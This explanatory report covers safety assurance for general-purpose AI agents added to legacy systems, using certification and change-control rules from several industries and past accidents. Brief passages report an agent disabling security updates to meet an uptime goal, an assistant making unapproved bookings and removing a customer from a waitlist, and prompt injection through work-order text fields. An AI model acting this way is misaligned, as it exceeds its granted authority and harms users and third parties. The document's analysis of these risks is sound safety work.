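# Safety assurance when general-purpose AI is added to systems not designed for it

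## What a retrofit is and why general-purpose AI is hard to add safely

A retrofit is a part or function added to a system that is already in service, called the host system. For example, factories fit new sensors to old machines, airlines install new electronics in aircraft that have flown for years, and companies connect new programs to 20-year-old accounting software. Organisations now also add general-purpose AI to business software, vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant whose designers did not plan for it. The combination is not necessarily safe just because the AI and the host system each have a good record on their own. The reason lies in how engineers and regulators approve systems.

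### How a system wins approval

Approval starts from hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as an overfilled tank or a train on an occupied track. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers list the hazards, then try to remove each one or, failing that, reduce its effects. If the hazard is fire, they take away fuel and sources of ignition. Where that is impossible, they install a suppression system and then consider what happens if it fails, because that failure is a new hazard. After several rounds, they have a set of requirements for the behaviour that matters and a description of the surroundings in which they expect the system to work.

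Engineers must show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the finished system meets the specifications, and that anything in the system that no requirement called for does no unacceptable harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call this last property innocuity. In their example, engineers needed only a few trigonometric functions, but the system included the whole software library that contained them.

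Testing alone takes too long to show that a system meets the strictest safety requirements. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and its owners know nothing else about it, the best prediction is roughly even odds that it will run for another *n* hours without failing. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures down to about one in a billion flight hours, so testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Knowledge of the design makes up much of the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that engineers who have good grounds to be 95% confident that a design contains no faults can treat *n* hours without failure as support for about 10*n* more.

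The engineers set all of this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard British definition, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), ends with the words "safe for a given application in a given environment". A regulator, or the manager who carries the risk, approves one configuration for one kind of use. In civil aviation, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, manufacturers, maintenance firms and airlines can each make their own safety argument because commercial flights all take place in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft, by contrast, do such varied work that the authority, which regulates them in Britain, wants an argument built around the particular context of each.

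### Why a retrofit weakens the evidence

A retrofit changes a system's configuration and often its use. The old test results and years of trouble-free service remain true, but they describe the system before the change. Safety arguments for linked systems often state their dependence on configuration. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, which gives guidance on drawing such arguments as diagrams, includes the option of arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration. Changing B then removes a premise from the argument for A, even if A is unchanged.

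Good evidence about an added component is not enough to show that it is safe in a particular system. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum performance standards for many kinds of aircraft parts. Its *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that meeting a standard entitles a firm to make the part, but installing it requires separate approval under the rules for the specific aircraft, because the standard is not tied to any particular aircraft.

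Failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that are all working correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby place the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in a group of failures where such interactions caused the disaster or made a component fault catastrophic. In the keynote lecture *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls a smaller, harmless case from a 1995 report by Garlan and colleagues, who had tried to build a system out of components designed for reuse. The components exchanged messages in incompatible ways, and several assumed that they would run the main event loop, the part of a program that decides what it handles next. The developers had documented their components in good faith, without knowing that these features would clash.

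So a retrofit can go wrong even when every part works. Regulators have tests for which changes need a new approval, but even a minor change can violate an assumption that the original designers never wrote down.

### What general-purpose AI adds to the problem

General-purpose AI is a model trained for many tasks, not built or specified for the particular one it is given. Most of these models are large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that takes actions through software tools or machines, step by step, towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "scaffolding" for the tools and code that developers put around a model to make this possible. Self-driving cars and chess engines also act in a loop, but according to *Risks and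 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents built on language models are new in the range of things they can do.

A hypothetical water utility runs its pumps through a control system from 1998 and schedules repairs in work-order software from 2006. It adds an AI agent to these systems, and the agent handles 50,000 tasks a year, or about 137 a day. At first the agent only reads records and answers questions from staff. Later the utility lets it write work orders, which send crews to sites, and after that it lets the agent change pump settings.

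The same utility could have bought a vibration alarm for its pumps. Its one fixed function is to send a signal when vibration passes a set level. An engineer can describe that function on a page, test it at the limits, and work out what follows if the signal is late, wrong or missing. Someone still has to check whether the alarm conflicts with the 1998 control system, but that person knows what the alarm does.

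Nobody can write that page for the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, lists the pursuit of underspecified objectives among the things that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. In its example, an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they cause restarts, which meets its goal as written. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) observes that correctness is hard to specify and hard to check for a generic language model with the power to act. The innocuity check is affected most. The trigonometry library's surplus was some unused mathematics, but nearly everything a model trained on a large share of the world's text can do is surplus to the utility's requirements,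 and somebody has to argue that all of it is harmless.

Its output also varies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies note in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that engineers usually build randomness into language models on purpose, so that the same input does not always produce the same response. AI agents can remain inconsistent even when this randomness is turned down. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks, with the deliberate randomness off wherever the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always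 succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so.

Rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning also made many models perform worse. Yet most of the same agents coped well with tools that timed out or returned errors, the kind of fault a conventional test would focus on.

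Better models may fix some of this. The newest ones in the study, from mid-2026, broke explicit rules less often than their predecessors and estimated their own chances of success more accurately. But across 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. They used two benchmarks and one set of scaffolding for each, so the exact scores may not apply to a water utility. The gap between what an agent can do and what it does every time probably does apply, and it matters more when no person reviews the result.

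Sensitivity to text is also a security risk, because an agent takes in its instructions and its material through the same channel. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts commands into an email or a web page, and an agent that reads it may carry them out. At the invented utility, technicians, contractors and customers have been filling in the work-order software's free-text fields since 2006. A strange remark in one of them could do little harm while only people read it. Once the agent reads those fields, anyone who can write in them has some influence over what the agent does, including, by the last stage, what it does with the pumps.

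If the utility watched the agent for a year, it would certainly detect a serious error rate of one task per thousand, which would mean 50 errors a year. If all 50,000 tasks went by without a serious error, the rule for testing alone would support about even odds of a second clean year, provided that year resembled the first. Understanding a design brings a tenfold improvement, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that kind of understanding infeasible for AI at present.

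The utility does not control the model, which may well change after testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers continue to alter their systems after release, often through further training. A customer who reaches a model over the internet can therefore end up with a different component from the one it tested, without having changed anything itself. Conventional software has this weakness too. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows systems, including machines in hospitals, banks and airlines. The firm's initial explanation, as Shaw paraphrases it, was that it had validated its code in February and had released only data that night. CrowdStrike was able to find the flaw within hours, but a change in a model's behaviour may not cause a crash that would reveal it.

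### Authority, and the order of the work

The remaining difficulty is access. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that was trying to get its user into gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system and reserved places outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not reverse this. The report is a single press account with little technical detail, but it shows why a description of an agent's job is a poor guide to its effects. The assistant was able to take both actions even though the user had approved neither.

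Authority here means what an added part can do to the host system, whether or not anyone intends it. A vibration alarm's authority extends little beyond its purpose. An agent's authority extends as far as its logins and tools allow, and the six agencies hold that these privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In the invented utility, the claim that the agent "only reads" is true if its account cannot write. If the account can write and only the instructions forbid it, the utility has granted the agent more authority than it realizes.

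Each step in the example widens that authority. An agent that only reads can still mislead an operator with a made-up figure. One that writes work orders can cause a crew to shut down the wrong pump, even if it isn't connected to the control system. Letting an agent control pump settings goes further than the agencies recommend. CISA and its partners place language models mostly in business networks, well above the controllers that run machinery, and say the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. The six agencies would keep agents to low-risk tasks, so a utility that lets one control pump settings would need strong evidence that this is safe.

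Experts disagree about what safety assurance should try to prove. Many developers aim to make the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is intrinsically difficult and would focus on the system around the model, adding outside checks that hold even when the model is wrong. They concede that their approach has a weakness, since checking the result of a task that only AI can do will often require more AI. Still, their approach seems better for a retrofit, because the utility can't rebuild the model but can decide what it connects to.

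The utility first decides whether the change reopens the original approval, then writes down the assumptions built into the old system and traces everything the agent touches. Next it analyses the hazards in both the business software and the plant, limits what the agent can do, and checks that staff can still run the combined system. It then tests the combined system, argues that it is safe, and decides who is accountable for it. The utility reassesses whenever the agent's powers or the model change.

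## Decide whether the change reopens the original approval

Regulators have written tests to separate the changes an owner can make to an approved system alone from those that need outside review. Requiring a new approval for every replaced bulb would make maintenance impractical, but if owners could change anything without review, the system in use would soon no longer be the one the regulator approved.

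This decision affects how much of the safety evidence has to be produced again. It can also affect which edition of the rules the changed system has to meet, and safety standards have often become stricter since the original approval.

### How aviation sorts changes

When the FAA approves an aircraft design, it issues a type certificate. The certification basis is the set of rules, with their dates, that the manufacturer had to meet to get the certificate. Many of those rules can still apply to aircraft built decades later.

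Until the early 1940s, an aircraft manufacturer that wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate. This was a light burden because standards changed little over short periods, the FAA explained in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal. When standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor reserved new certificates for very extensive changes. Manufacturers kept amending the same designs, and by 2000 some aircraft in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. Although each version differed little from the last, the newest could differ considerably from the original. The FAA had no authority to require newer standards simply to make such an aircraft safer. In 2000 it reversed the default, so a changed design now has to meet the latest rules unless an exception applies.

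The current text is in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, part of the government's online edition, defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Almost every other change is major, and major changes fall into three classes:

- Substantial changes are so extensive that the applicant has to show almost from the beginning that the aircraft complies. Section 21.19 requires a new type certificate for them. Going from four engines to two is an example.
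- Significant changes need no new type certificate, but under section 21.101 the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application.
- Changes that are not significant can stay under earlier rules, as long as these are no older than the ones in the existing certification basis.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. Building the whole fuselage from composite instead of metal would change the principles of construction. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives pressurising an unpressurised cabin and operating a land plane from water as examples of changes that invalidate the assumptions.

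Even after a significant change, the applicant can keep the old rules for areas that the change does not affect. It can also keep them for affected areas if the FAA finds that complying with the newer rules would be impractical or would not "contribute materially to the level of safety". For most aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less, the old rules apply by default, but the FAA can impose a newer one if it finds the change significant in some area. If a design feature is too unusual for even the latest rules to cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. General-purpose AI with any influence over flight would probably need them.

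If a change is found "not significant", the applicant must still produce evidence that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, but older rules apply. The FAA can add newer rules where the older ones are inadequate.

The applicant proposes a classification and the FAA makes the final decision. Splitting a large change into small ones should not affect the classification, because the FAA also counts earlier changes that did not update the rules the aircraft must meet. If a manufacturer has already raised an aircraft's weight by 3 percent and 4 percent and now proposes another 5 percent, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent.

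Firms other than the manufacturer may well supply many AI additions. Under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a firm that does not hold the type certificate must apply for a supplemental type certificate (STC) if it makes a major change that falls short of substantial. The manufacturer can choose between an STC and an amendment to its own certificate, and both must meet section 21.101. The FAA wrote the 2000 rule this way partly to stop manufacturers from using the STC procedure to avoid newer standards. An STC legally consists of the FAA's approval of the change together with the type certificate already issued, so the other firm's approval depends on the manufacturer's.

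### The 2026 proposals

Much of this depends on what counts as an assumption used for certification. The FAA's current guidance defines these assumptions as the evaluations and decisions that led to the approval of the product's characteristics, which could cover almost anything. In April 2024 the agency set up a committee to reconsider the rule, which an international review of the Boeing 737 MAX had criticised for not requiring engineers to judge each change in the context of the whole aircraft. The committee's second report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), appeared in July. The report notes a perception that people use the definition as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant.

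The committee wants to classify changes by their effect on what it calls product key characteristics, which are high-level descriptions of an aircraft such as its physical layout, system architecture, kinds of operation, operating limits, crew requirements and maintenance concept. A product-level change would be any change that affects these characteristics, and only a product-level change could be significant. The assumptions used for certification would be the conditions, architectures, behaviours, environments and uses under which the applicant showed that the aircraft complied. These assumptions would no longer hold when a change to the key characteristics creates or alters hazards so much that engineers cannot reuse the original approach to showing compliance, for instance because they need new test methods. A substantial change would be a significant change after which the applicant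 has to establish nearly all the compliance data again.

The committee's examples give some idea of how adding AI might be classified. Turning a piloted helicopter into one that can also fly without a pilot is significant, and so is reducing the flight crew on a large airliner. Voice-activated helicopter controls probably are too. An emergency system that lands the aircraft by itself is not significant, because the committee assumes the pilot is incapacitated and nobody uses the system in normal flight. Software updates to a helicopter's avionics are not significant either, provided they don't change the pilot's interface or require new verification methods.

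A firm could present a language model in the cockpit as a software update, but conventional avionics methods would not be enough to verify it. Under the committee's definition, the need for new methods suggests that the old assumptions no longer hold. But if the model affected only one minor system, it would not alter the aircraft's key characteristics, so the change could still count as "not significant" no matter how hard the model was to verify.

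In August 2025, regulators from several countries, who advise on the rule through the International Authorities Working Group, told the committee that its earlier definition of a product-level change was complex and imprecise. They thought that revising it was likely to add subjectivity and change the number of significant findings, probably downwards. They also objected that the definition of assumptions was ambiguous and might be too restrictive. The committee then simplified both definitions, so the warning about fewer significant findings applied to an earlier draft. The concern remains reasonable, because the new wording still limits significance to changes in high-level characteristics.

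The two groups also disagree about rules written after the original approval. Suppose regulators have tightened the standard for fuel tanks since an aircraft was certified, and the manufacturer now changes the wing. Under the regulation, the FAA considers related revisions to the rules when it decides whether the change is significant. Under its own guidance, however, the FAA may not use the importance of a later rule as a reason to classify a change as significant. The FAA committee would resolve the contradiction by leaving later rules out of the decision. The international authorities want to keep considering them, arguing that if regulators have raised a standard and a change affects the area it covers, the assumptions behind the original approval may no longer be valid.

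The committee replies that, in past practice, a newer rule has never made a change significant that was not already significant by itself. It expects that regulators would apply such a test inconsistently, and that one important new rule would force applicants to meet the latest version of every other rule for the affected area. It proposes instead letting applicants use older rules "unless earlier amendments are determined to be inadequate".

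Under the committee's wording, if regulators later publish detailed standards for AI in aircraft, those standards could not make an AI addition significant. The FAA would have to find the older rules inadequate in each case. That should be easy, since the older rules were written without AI in mind, but officials would have to recognise the problem in an application where the applicant describes the change as minor or routine.

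Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 accepted the report as written, six accepted it with comments or exceptions, and one did not submit a ballot. The voting members came from manufacturers, other aviation firms and trade associations, which would save money if fewer changes were classified as significant. The vote is therefore not independent evidence that the proposals are safe, though the members' arguments may still be right. The proposals are only advice to the FAA, and the wording of section 21.101 had not changed as of mid-August 2026.

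### Rail: six criteria and an outside assessor

European railways use a broader test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to technical and operational changes, and to organisational ones that could affect operations or maintenance. The company making the change, called the proposer, first considers whether it affects safety at all. If it does, and no national rule defines significance, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

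1. Failure consequence: the credible worst case if the system fails, taking into account safety barriers outside it.
2. Novelty: what is new to the railway sector, and also what is new to the organisation making the change.
3. Complexity of the change.
4. Monitoring: whether the organisation would be unable to watch the change throughout its life and intervene.
5. Reversibility: whether the organisation would be unable to return to the old system.
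6. Additionality: whether the change is significant together with other recent safety-related changes that were not significant individually.

The criteria have no weights or thresholds. This lets a proposer take account of an unusual risk, but it also lets two competent proposers reach different conclusions about the same change. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to document why. If it is significant, the proposer must carry out a full risk assessment, and a competent, independent body, which may belong to the proposer's company, must assess both the process and its results. Some significant changes also need action from the national safety authority, such as a new authorisation for a vehicle.

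Novelty would count against almost any AI agent today. A railway that has run computers for 40 years could still be new to a system whose behaviour varies with the phrasing of a request. Monitoring is also a problem if the agent does more work than staff can check. Reversibility may count in the agent's favour, at least at first, because disconnecting an agent is easier than rebuilding a bridge.

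If a proposer finds that an AI addition is a significant change, it has three ways to show that the risk is acceptable, according to the European Commission. It can follow an established code of practice, compare the change with a similar system that experience has shown to be safe, or estimate the risk explicitly. An organisation that is among the first to use an agent for a task will probably have neither a suitable code nor a comparable system. It would then have to estimate the risk explicitly, but it is hard to estimate how often a general-purpose model will fail, for the reasons given in the introduction. The proposer must also make sure that risks from its suppliers are managed, and it can use contracts to involve the suppliers in the assessment. A small railway may find it hard to get such terms from a large AI developer.

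### Nuclear plants: a malfunction with a different result

Each American nuclear plant has an operating licence and a safety analysis report that describes the accidents and malfunctions its engineers have considered. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the federal regulations determines which changes the plant's owner can make without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* covers additions as well as modifications and removals, and procedures as well as equipment, as long as the change affects a design function.

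The owner needs a licence amendment if the answer to any of eight questions is yes. Four are whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers, the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Another is whether the change could cause a different type of accident. The other three, as worded in a parallel rule for spent-fuel storage (FindLaw), are whether it could cause a malfunction "with a different result", whether it exceeds or alters a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and whether it departs from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis. The revision published in the Federal Register (1999) introduced the principle of a minimal increase.

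For software, the most useful question is whether a malfunction could have a different result from those already analysed. Suppose a plant replaces several separate analogue controllers with digital ones that all run the same program. Each new controller may be more reliable than the one it replaces, which makes a malfunction less likely, but one software fault can now disable all of them at once. If the safety analysis considered only the loss of one controller at a time, the owner must seek NRC approval for the change, even though each controller has improved.

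An AI agent that operates several pieces of equipment raises the same problem. It may make fewer mistakes than the people who used to operate each piece separately, but a single misunderstanding can affect all the equipment, which a comparison of error rates would not show.

Owners resolve most changes without answering the full set of questions. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that each operating reactor went through about 475 screenings a year, and about five led to a full evaluation. The test therefore depends heavily on the initial screening, where an engineer decides whether a change affects a design function. The engineer could easily screen out an AI addition described as an office tool.

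### Medical devices and process plants

Many medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance for makers of devices already on sale, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its cleared specification, usually needs no new submission. Otherwise the maker probably has to submit if the change does any of the following:

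- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control
- requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm
- could significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the device's intended use.

The maker decides this itself and records its reasons. The European Union also leaves the first judgement to makers. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, EU guidance makes them responsible for justifying, case by case, that a change to a device's design or intended purpose is not significant. They must show the documented result to the authorities on request.

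The FDA's focus on harm suits AI additions better than a focus on hardware would. Suppose a maker adds a language model that summarises a heart monitor's readings for nurses. The sensors and alarms don't change, but a summary could leave out a dangerous rhythm. That is a new risk of serious harm, so the maker would probably need a new clearance.

The chemical industry has learned from experience how much damage an unreviewed change can do. In 1974, workers at the Nypro plant in Flixborough, England, removed one of its six reactors after finding a crack in it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody calculated the forces that the pipe's bent shape would put on the flexible joints at its ends. On 1 June the pipe assembly gave way, and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

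The disaster did much to establish management of change, a written procedure that a plant follows before it alters anything that could affect safety. In the United States, the process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it for plants that handle large quantities of hazardous chemicals. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification. For any other change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the company must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up. The company itself approves the change, and inspectors can examine the records later.

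An AI agent cannot be a replacement in kind for a conventional controller. It can do far more than the controller's specification allows for, so it does not satisfy that specification in any useful sense. Even a new version of the same model would qualify only if the old version had a specification precise enough to check the new one against.

### Business software

Most business software has no safety certificate that a change could reopen. Companies usually have an internal procedure in which one person requests a change, others test and approve it, and the change is recorded. In some sectors, the law requires such a procedure. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their information systems in a controlled way. A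 bank that connects an AI agent to its payment software therefore needs a documented approval, but the act does not generally require prior approval from the bank's financial supervisor.

Such procedures depend on somebody raising a change request. But an employee who gives an existing agent access to one more folder, or switches on an AI feature in a program the company already uses, may not think of this as a change to a system.

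| Sector | What triggers a review | Who decides | What the owner must show again |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Configuration or construction not retained, or certification assumptions no longer valid | Applicant proposes, FAA decides | That the change and affected areas comply, with the latest rules if significant; almost everything if substantial |
| EU rail | An effect on safety, judged against six criteria | Proposer, unless a national rule applies | A full risk assessment, independently assessed, if significant |
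| US nuclear | A yes to any of eight questions about the safety analysis | Plant owner; the NRC if any answer is yes | The parts of the safety analysis that the change alters |
| US medical devices (510(k)) | Possible significant effect on harm, safeguards or clinical performance | Maker; the FDA if the maker submits | That the changed device is still substantially equivalent |
| US process plants | Anything except a replacement in kind | Company | Technical basis, safety effects, procedures and training |
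| EU banks | Any change to information systems | Bank | Tests and approval under its own procedures |

In five of the six sectors, the organisation that wants the change is the first to decide whether it reopens the original approval. In aviation, the applicant only proposes an answer, but still chooses how to describe the change. A separate EU test, "substantial modification", can determine who takes on a manufacturer's legal duties.

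### Running the water utility's agent through two tests

The hypothetical water utility may have no certificate that adding the agent could reopen, and neither aviation nor rail rules apply to it. Applying both tests to it still shows how much the answer depends on which test is used.

While the agent only reads records and answers questions, adding it would almost certainly count as not significant under the aviation test, because the plant keeps its layout, construction and way of operating. The closest items in the FAA committee's lists are better diagnostic equipment and new data links, and neither is significant. The result of the rail test is less clear. Operators might act on a figure that the agent has made up, so the utility could not claim that the change has no effect on safety and would have to apply the six criteria. Novelty and complexity suggest a significant change, while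 the ease of disconnecting the agent and the presence of experienced operators suggest the opposite. The utility could defend either conclusion if it wrote down its reasons.

The tests' results differ most when the agent starts to write work orders. The agent still has no connection to the pumps, an aviation engineer would not count the work-order software as part of the product, and the old ways of showing that the pumps are safe would still work. "Not significant" therefore remains the likelier result, although somebody could argue that the agent changes the plant's maintenance concept, which the committee counts as a key characteristic. Under the rail criteria, however, the change is probably significant, because a crew could shut down the wrong pump, staff would struggle to check every order, and the earlier decision to let the agent read records now counts too. The utility would then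 need a full risk assessment and an independent assessor.

Once the agent can change pump settings, both tests suggest that the original approval should be reopened. The committee lists a move from manned to autonomous operation among the changes that could invalidate certification assumptions, and the designers of the 1998 control system presumably expected a trained operator to choose the settings. Under the rail criteria, the possible consequences alone would probably be enough to reopen the approval.

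The rail result is more convincing for work orders because the harm comes through people who act on what the agent writes, which a test centred on the physical product tends to miss. But a utility in a hurry can convince itself that the rail test gives the answer it prefers. The nuclear question about a different result would help. If a mistaken batch of work orders could take a main pump and its standby out of service on the same morning, and the original analysis covered the loss of only one, the utility would have a clear reason for a review without having to decide how much novelty is too much.

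### Whether old rules should stand

Once a change is under review, owners often prefer to keep as many of the old rules as they can to avoid the cost of meeting newer ones. The FAA acknowledged in 2000 that aircraft had become very expensive to develop, and that making unaffected areas meet later standards could be unreasonably costly. It also thought that older designs were not necessarily unsafe, because in practice they had features that addressed the intent of most current standards.

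A better argument is that strict rules can prevent improvements. The FAA committee's list of changes that are not significant includes modifications that make a helicopter's fuel system more likely to survive a crash, and a seat designed to crash standards introduced after the helicopter was certified. If installing the seat meant updating much of the cabin, some owners would keep the old seat and passengers would be worse off. Regulators can also apply a new rule directly to existing aircraft when a danger is serious enough, without waiting for owners to propose changes.

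However, the decisions to keep the old rules can each be reasonable but add up to an unreasonable result. A design can stay in production for decades and gradually become a different product that nobody has examined as a whole. Counting earlier changes helps only if people recognise them as relevant. Regulators can impose new rules on existing aircraft, but this protection is slow because they have used it when the need was already clear. The applicant, who pays for any extra work, is also the first to judge whether a change is significant.

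The argument that reopening approval prevents improvements is weaker for AI than for seats. Engineers can test a seat against a published standard and be fairly sure it will not affect anything else, but they cannot yet do that with a general-purpose model. The people who wrote the host system's old rules also had no reason to consider such a model.

Still, not every AI addition should reopen the whole approval. An agent that reads maintenance records might notice a failing pump that staff had overlooked, but a utility that had to reassess its entire plant before installing the agent would probably never do so. A sensible compromise is close to the basic principle of the aviation rule. The old rules can continue to apply to the parts of the host system that the change does not affect, while the AI and everything it affects should meet current standards, with special requirements where no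 standard exists. To work out which parts are affected, the utility has to compare the change with the assumptions behind the original approval, which may never have been written down for a control system from 1998.

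## Write down what the old system takes for granted

The designers of the invented utility's 1998 control system had no reason to record that a person would choose every pump setting, because they didn't expect anything else to do it. Engineers tend to write down the conditions they had to argue about and leave out the ones that seemed permanent. A safeguard can then depend for decades on a condition nobody has listed, and it keeps working until a change makes that condition false.

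Other conditions were once common knowledge. The people who knew the reason for a limit retire, or staff drop a habit that a later modification depends on.

Conditions that nobody had written down contributed to the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 and to an American stockbroker's loss of more than $460 million in 2012. Neither case involved a general-purpose model.

### Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over southern Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes what followed. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received two warnings, one of fire and one of smoke or hydraulic mist. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that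 had no automatic extinguishing system. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

Haddon-Cave, a British judge, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to design flaws from three decades. In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air between the engines, through a compartment that also contained fuel pipes. In about 1979, its successor, British Aerospace, added another hot duct for a cooling unit. In about 1989, the company made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature.

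Refuelling in the air undermined an older safeguard that was safe only while the aircraft stood still. If a tank was too full, a relief valve let fuel out of the aircraft before the pressure could do damage. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *A "Normal" Accident* explains that, when crews refuelled on the ground, this fuel fell onto the tarmac. In flight, the valve worked as before, but the air blew the fuel against the side of the aircraft, and some got in through gaps between the panels. Refuelling in the air also used higher pressures and flow rates, which made an overflow more likely.

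Investigators could not examine the wreckage because most of it disappeared from the crash site. The review therefore identifies an overflow during refuelling as only the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. It states with certainty that a hot duct ignited the fuel.

The RAF had several warnings. In the mid-1980s, according to FlightGlobal, flight tests of another version of the Nimrod identified the danger that vented fuel could reach a hot pipe, but nobody corrected it on XV230's version. Fuel leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, and no one analysed the trend. Because leaks seldom led to anything worse, staff came to regard them as normal.

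The best opportunity to find the flaws came between 2001 and 2005, when new regulations required a safety case for the fleet. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of it. According to the executive summary on Parallel Project Training's site, the company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both groups. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft later classified it as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the company's reports.

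The review found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Part of that record dated from before the aircraft could refuel in the air, and the fleet was used much more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The relief valve's hidden condition was also tested only when a tank overflowed in the air, which may have happened very few times in those 30 years.

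The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. It would probably have identified the duct as a hazard, since anyone who inspected the compartment could see it next to the fuel pipes. The path of the vented fuel was less obvious, and finding it required asking where the fuel went when the aircraft was moving.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS went wrong on 1 August 2012, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, which are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

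SMARS had once included a function named Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped when it should.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had previously switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and no procedure required a colleague to check.

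When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Leaving Power Peg on the servers was harmless as long as no order carried its flag. Giving the flag a new meaning was safe if every server received the new code. Even a stray call to Power Peg would have done limited damage in 2003, when the counter still worked. Different people made these decisions over nine years, and nobody had a list showing how one decision relied on another.

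Knight's emergency response was also based on an assumption, that the previous version of the code was safe to run. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, since restoring the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update. But orders with the flag were still arriving, and the previous version contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began to malfunction too.

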